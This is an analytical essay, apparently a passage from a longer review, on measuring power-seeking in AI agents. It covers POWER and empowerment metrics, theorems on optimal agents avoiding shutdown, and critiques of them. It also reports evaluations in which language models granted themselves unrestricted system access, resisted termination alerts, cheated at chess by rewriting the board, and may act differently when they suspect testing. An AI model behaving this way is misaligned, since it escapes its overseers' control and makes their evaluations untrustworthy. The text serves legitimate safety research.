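Empowerment and POWER can rank options differently when control is incomplete. In an example adapted from Tarsney, an agent must leave the ring through one of two doors, and will then land in one of eight sealed rooms. Behind door A, it can rule out one room and lands in one of the other seven at random. Behind door B, it can pick one room to land in with probability 0.3, and lands in each of the others with probability 0.1. Door A gives slightly more influence over where the agent lands, with 0.19 bits of empowerment compared with 0.15 for door B. But with random rewards as above, door B's influence is worth more on average, giving a POWER of 0.578 compared with 0.556 for door A.

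POWER also depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if the distribution rewards only being in an inescapable state, that state has the highest POWER. A POWER value therefore means little unless the researcher reports the distribution and the discount factor.

### Central positions and rival agents

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and a colleague computed POWER in several grid worlds. In a 3-by-3 grid, it was highest in the centre and lowest in the corners. This is easy to check for a very short-sighted agent that can move in four directions or stay. It can choose among three cells from a corner, four from an edge and five from the centre, so its POWER is 0.75, 0.8 and 0.83 respectively.

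In a maze, the pattern depended on how far ahead the agent looked. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was about equally high at every junction, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends. As Harris raised the discount factor from 0.01 to 0.99, the high values concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. The agent's best cell could be up to ten steps from one junction but at most seven from another, which matters only to an agent that values distant rewards. The same shift appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

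However, this concentration is relative, because Harris's animation rescales its colours for each discount factor. The brightest cell is always the one with the highest POWER, however small its lead. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one certain step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, neighbouring cells in the maze therefore differ by at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent loses little by being away from the middle, because it can always walk back.

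A follow-up, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), put two agents in a maze of 31 cells. The agent representing a human learned first, and its policy stayed fixed while the agent representing a powerful AI learned. Their rewards were unrelated, but positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. Over all 961 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54 with a discount factor of 0.1 and −0.32 with 0.99.

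When the researchers stopped the agents from sharing a cell, both correlations became −0.45. Short-sighted agents now had a common interest in keeping apart, which reduced the conflict. But the far-sighted AI could now trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and its POWER was highest where it could do so. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly at discount factors above 0.9.

These results support the idea that agents with unrelated goals can come into conflict, but the set-up makes conflict more likely. In the first version, the agents could pass through each other, so the AI's position could affect the human's POWER only if the human's rewards depended on it. They did, because rewards were assigned at random to combinations of the two agents' positions. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, there would have been no conflict until the agents could block each other.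 The correlations also describe the value of positions, not how often trained agents move to them.

### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues go further and prove that, in certain environments, optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose cell 4 of the ring is again an inescapable pit, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. It will walk to the cell with the highest reward and stay there, so it enters the pit only if the pit has the highest reward.

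If a reward function gives the eight cells different values, there are 40,320 ways of assigning those values to the cells. The pit has the highest reward in 5,040 of them, so the agent avoids it in the other 35,280. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour avoiding the pit. The theorems extend this result to more complicated environments that have a similar symmetry. If the long-run possibilities after one action include a copy of those after another, then at least half of the reassignments that favour one of the two actions favour the one with more possibilities.

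Such models often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, so the same argument implies that optimal agents tend to avoid it. The result requires a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal agent. The result also predicts narrow occupancy. An agent that avoids the pit still settles in one cell and ends with an occupancy entropy of 0 bits.

An option with less POWER can be the better choice for most goals. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, includes a small environment where one path leaves the agent with no further choices and another leaves it with one. For rewards drawn from a certain skewed distribution, the path with no further choices is optimal about 91% of the time. POWER is an average, so large gains for a few goals can raise an option's POWER even if most goals would be slightly better served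 by a different option.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the process producing the agent's behaviour be *retargetable*, meaning that changing the settings of that process can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. The process is usually training, and its settings are the rewards used, whereas in the earlier test of an agent's steering, retargetability was a property of the agent itself.

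On the ring, the proof works by swapping rewards. If the pit has the highest reward, swapping its reward with any other cell's sends the agent to that cell instead. The seven possible swaps all give different reward functions, so at least seven times as many reward functions lead the agent away from the pit as into it.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple. The player can end up at far more screens after 1,000 steps by leaving the first room, so a method that could reach any of them would leave the room for most rewards. DQN, an older learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room for any of the rewards they consider. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable and so to produce more power-seeking.

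An agent that picks one of the ring's eight cells at random and walks there also satisfies the theorem. It avoids the pit seven times out of eight without trying to keep its options open. When many outcomes are possible, avoiding one of them is therefore weak evidence of power-seeking, unless the researcher compares the agent with one that picks its destination at random.

The theorem also extends to goals that training leaves undetermined. Suppose an agent has learned a goal at random from those consistent with its training behaviour, and then faces a shutdown decision in a situation from which it cannot reach any state it saw in training. The rewards of the new states do not affect how well a goal fits the training, so for a far-sighted agent, most of the fitting goals favour avoiding shutdown. This makes the argument more applicable to trained agents, but it assumes that they learn something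 like a reward function and that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit.

### Whether the theorems describe trained agents

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his informal account saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it treats reward as what a trained agent wants. Most training methods use reward to adjust a neural network, and the trained network may pursue something else or have no single goal. He recommended the work on retargetability as more realistic about rewards. That work's footnotes make the same distinction between reward and goals, but its prediction about advanced agents still relies on the speculation that different rewards would give them different internal goals.

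One of Thorstad's three objections to using the 2019 theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk is that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to be well placed to achieve its goals might have the goal of helping people, so the argument still needs a claim about what the agent's goals are.

He next objects that the result depends on how the model represents shutdown. Suppose that instead of a pit, the ring has a door to a sealed region with 100 connected states, where the agent only counts sheep. If every state has an independent random reward, the best of the 107 states lies in the sealed region 93% of the time, so most agents would choose to go there. If the agent regards all 100 sealed states as equally good, the figure falls to 12.5%. A count of options is only as meaningful as the model's division of the world into states. The same problem arose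 when dividing cell 0 into sub-cells changed an entropy reduction.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave from the rewards it could have had. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street far more than robbing her. Someone could swap those values on paper, but that doesn't mean he could easily have grown up with the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of reassignments that favor a bad act, without making him any more likely to commit one.

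Tarsney, who responds to an earlier draft of Thorstad's paper, tries to establish how much remains true if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He describes a position by the *lotteries* it makes available, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it also allows a small improvement on each of those lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Having more money or computing power might approximate this last condition.

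Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict those choices for all random agents. In the example of the two doors, an agent that finds one room terrible and the rest perfect is certain to get a perfect room through door A and has a 0.9 chance through door B. For an agent that finds one room perfect and the rest worthless, the chance of getting the perfect room is 1/7 through door A and 0.3 through door B. The door most agents choose therefore depends on which kind of goal is more common. POWER and empowerment each give a complete ranking, so each must predict choices poorly for some kinds of goals.

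The exception is an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive to an agent with almost any goal, unless getting it required a large sacrifice or the agent already expected to do well without it. Tarsney expects the prediction to be much less useful in a world where many powerful agents keep each other in check.

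Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than it first appears, since Tarsney does not claim that real agents have random goals and Thorstad does not deny that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad seems right that one can learn little by counting reassignments about an agent whose training favours some goals over others. But it does not follow that training favours harmless goals, and neither author offers measurements of trained agents that would settle the matter.

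### A rise followed by a fall

If an agent gathers power in order to use it, its options should increase early in a run and decrease later. In reply to a reader's question, Harris described a machine that maximizes paperclips. It would first gather resources also useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins, then spend them on paperclips and lose the ability to do anything else. He proposed testing this by running an agent several times and plotting the POWER of each state it visits. Gladstone AI has since released POWERplay, a free program that computes POWER in small environments, so the test should be easy to run there.

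A single occupancy score cannot show this pattern because it ignores the order of visits. Suppose eight agents with different goals start in eight rooms, meet in a central hall and then go to eight different rooms. The entropy of their pooled positions is 3 bits at the start, 0 bits in the hall and 3 bits at the end. Averaging over the run hides the drop to 0 bits, when all eight agents needed the same place.

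On the ordinary ring the test would detect nothing, because every cell has the same POWER and the seeker's curve is flat. Even in a less regular world, a far-sighted measure leaves little room for a rise. If the agent can step from $s$ to $s'$ with certainty, then $s$ already offers everything that $s'$ does, only one step later. For rewards with an average of 1/2, it follows from the definition that

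$$\mathrm{POWER}(s') - \mathrm{POWER}(s) \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\left(\mathrm{POWER}(s') - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, POWER can rise by at most 0.005 in a step unless the agent gets lucky, such as by guessing a password correctly. It can fall much faster, as when an agent steps into the pit and loses nearly 0.4.

The limit exists because POWER assumes perfect play, so a position's score already includes every resource a perfect agent could gather from it. The same reader asked whether babies would then have more power than adults, since every decision closes off some options, and Harris agreed that they would. To see a rise, the researcher needs a shorter horizon or a measure that accounts for what this particular agent can do.

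A shorter horizon creates a different problem, because the route alone can produce the predicted rise and fall in empowerment. If a wall separates cells 3 and 4 of the ring and the agent walks the long way round from cell 4 to cell 3, its two-step empowerment starts at 1.58 bits, rises to 2.32 in the middle and returns to 1.58. Any agent that makes the trip produces these values, even one that repeats seven memorized steps, because both ends are dead ends and the only route between them passes through cells with more options.

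Stronger evidence of power-seeking would be an agent going out of its way to reach a position with more options than its task requires. The number of options does not have to fall afterwards. An agent that has to protect what it has achieved from interference may keep its extra options indefinitely, and one that is still preparing when the recording stops will show only a rise.

### Controls for a claim of power-seeking

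A small change to the walled ring shows which comparisons are needed. Put a switch in cell 5 that removes the wall for good. The agent starts in cell 4, where removing the wall would raise its two-step empowerment over positions from 1.58 to 2.32 bits. If its target is cell 3, using the switch is sensible, because the trip then takes four actions instead of seven. If its target is cell 6, which is two steps away in the other direction, the switch is no help. Four kinds of agents behave as follows:

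| Agent | Target in cell 3 | Target in cell 6 | Target in cell 6, switch visibly disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does only what the task needs | Presses | Does not press | Does not press |
| Wants extra options | Presses | Presses | Does not press |
| Presses switches from habit | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| Wanderer with the switch as a fourth action | Presses on a quarter of its choices in cell 5 | The same | The same |

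In the run with the target in cell 3, an agent that only does its task looks just like one that wants more options. To claim power-seeking, a researcher therefore needs a task in which extra options don't help a capable agent. The researcher also needs to compare the agent with an incapable one that moves around a lot, since that agent will eventually press the switch whatever the target is. Finally, the researcher has to make the options useless and see whether the agent stops pursuing them.

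The behavior of language models is one reason to take the habit row seriously. In the earlier grid-world test, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open. A researcher who equated keys with access might have called this power-seeking. In the earlier log-in experiment, agents received directions to the passwords and needed them for their work, so that experiment corresponds to the run with the target in cell 3.

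All of this assumes that the agent understands its situation. An agent that believes the disconnected switch still works may press it for options the switch no longer provides. An agent that is unsure of its target has a good reason to keep its options open, so it may press a switch that turns out to be useless. The researcher should therefore check what the agent knew before comparing its behavior.

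### Judging conduct directly

Most tests of power-seeking in language models put a model in a realistic situation and judge what it does, without calculating its options. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer in a sealed-off environment. Tasks such as configuring a remote log-in service or creating an account with limited rights required only certain permissions. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if a model created the account but also gave itself unrestricted access.

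Each run consisted of ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers ran every model ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. Some conditions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and some included a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked the records for attempts to survive, gain autonomy, acquire resources, modify the environment or conceal actions.

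The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. The researchers checked the flags and rejected 11 of them. After correcting for errors, they estimated rates from 0% for Grok-4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no other model above 1.6%. The threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The judge flagged seven tasks with the threat alone and 14 with neither the threat nor the warning about reviews.

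Gemini's higher rate appears to come largely from confusion. The model could see the names of later tasks in its instructions, and after finishing one task it often started the next without being asked, guessing what it involved. The researchers regard much of this as hallucination, but they did not score hallucination separately, so the 5.6% includes it. Influence-based measures have a similar problem. For example, Qwen2.5-32B got a high effective empowerment score because it strayed onto the real Reddit.

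Grok-4 Fast had the lowest rate of flagged behaviour partly because it stopped working on hard tasks after a few turns. It completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition. Across all the models, the rate of flagged behaviour was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% on tasks that took five or fewer. A model that stops early has fewer opportunities to misbehave, so Grok-4 Fast's low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were more persistent.

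To test the judge, the researchers also explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that it can recognize blatant cases, but subtle ones are harder. The researchers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed, agreed with it on all those they checked, and assumed that the rest were harmless. If the judge had missed power-seeking in 2% of the 2,749, there would be 55 additional cases, more than the 40 the researchers confirmed.

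The result also depends on which behaviours count as power-seeking. Partway through some runs, the models received a security alert telling them to abandon their task, with a code that their instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60–70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The study's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination and evading oversight, but the researchers recorded these refusals separately. That is defensible, because Claude treated the alert as an attempt to trick it and GPT-5.2 asked for a verified message, so the refusals could be sensible caution. But including them would have given a very different impression of the models' behaviour.

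Unlike a POWER calculation, this approach lets the judge consider why a model did something and whether its task required it, but the score depends on that judgment. Also measuring the model's permissions before and after each action would catch gains of access that the judge overlooked, though it would not show whether a gain was a power grab or a mistake.

### Anecdotes and suspected tests

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, think researchers studying scheming and power-seeking in AI often read too much into individual examples. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee,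 Nim, he found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

One of their examples is a study of language models that cheated at chess. In 74% of games, o3 tried to rewrite the board position, which they accept as good evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though a simpler explanation is that the model made a bad move.

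They raise a similar objection to tests in which a model is told to finish a task at all costs and then told to shut down. If the model sometimes continues, it may be because the instructions conflict. They suggest testing this with a harmless conflict, such as one where the model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent there, the shutdown result is little evidence of a drive to survive.

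SysAdmin avoids several of these faults, since it reports rates, includes a comparison without threats and has people check the flags. Some of its descriptions are still open to the same objection. SysAdmin describes it as self-preservation when Claude Opus 4.6 returned to failed tasks because its pass rate had dropped to 69%. The instructions set a 70% minimum, so the model may only have been trying to meet a stated requirement. A control could set the same minimum but attach a harmless consequence to missing it.

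Summerfield and colleagues accept that striking examples can reveal a risk worth studying, and they do not claim that power-seeking is unlikely. They criticize the use of such examples to support claims about what a model tends to do. The information measures in earlier sections need the same caution, because a single large rise in empowerment is also just one example, even though it is quantified.

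Another difficulty is that frontier models often suspect they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models could distinguish records of tests from records of real conversations with high accuracy. They caution that recognizing a test in someone else's conversation is different from realizing that one is in a test. But a model that can recognize tests in records has much of what it would need to behave differently during a test.

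Azarm and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by making their environment realistic and by searching the models' written reasoning for signs of suspicion. That search would miss a model that suspected a test but didn't write it down. Announcing a review for shortcuts made almost no difference, with 15 tasks flagged after the announcement and 14 without it. But a model that expects a review may still believe the work is real, so this comparison may not show how suspecting a test affects behavior.

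A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or take more liberties because it thinks nothing real is at stake, so suspicion could bias a score in either direction. Suspicion can change which positions the model moves to, though not the POWER or empowerment of each position, which depend only on what the environment allows. A curve of POWER over a run is therefore no less vulnerable to this bias than a judge's verdict. Researchers can vary how realistic the situation looks and check whether the result changes. If it does not, the model may still have recognised every version as a test, and its behaviour outside a test remains unknown.
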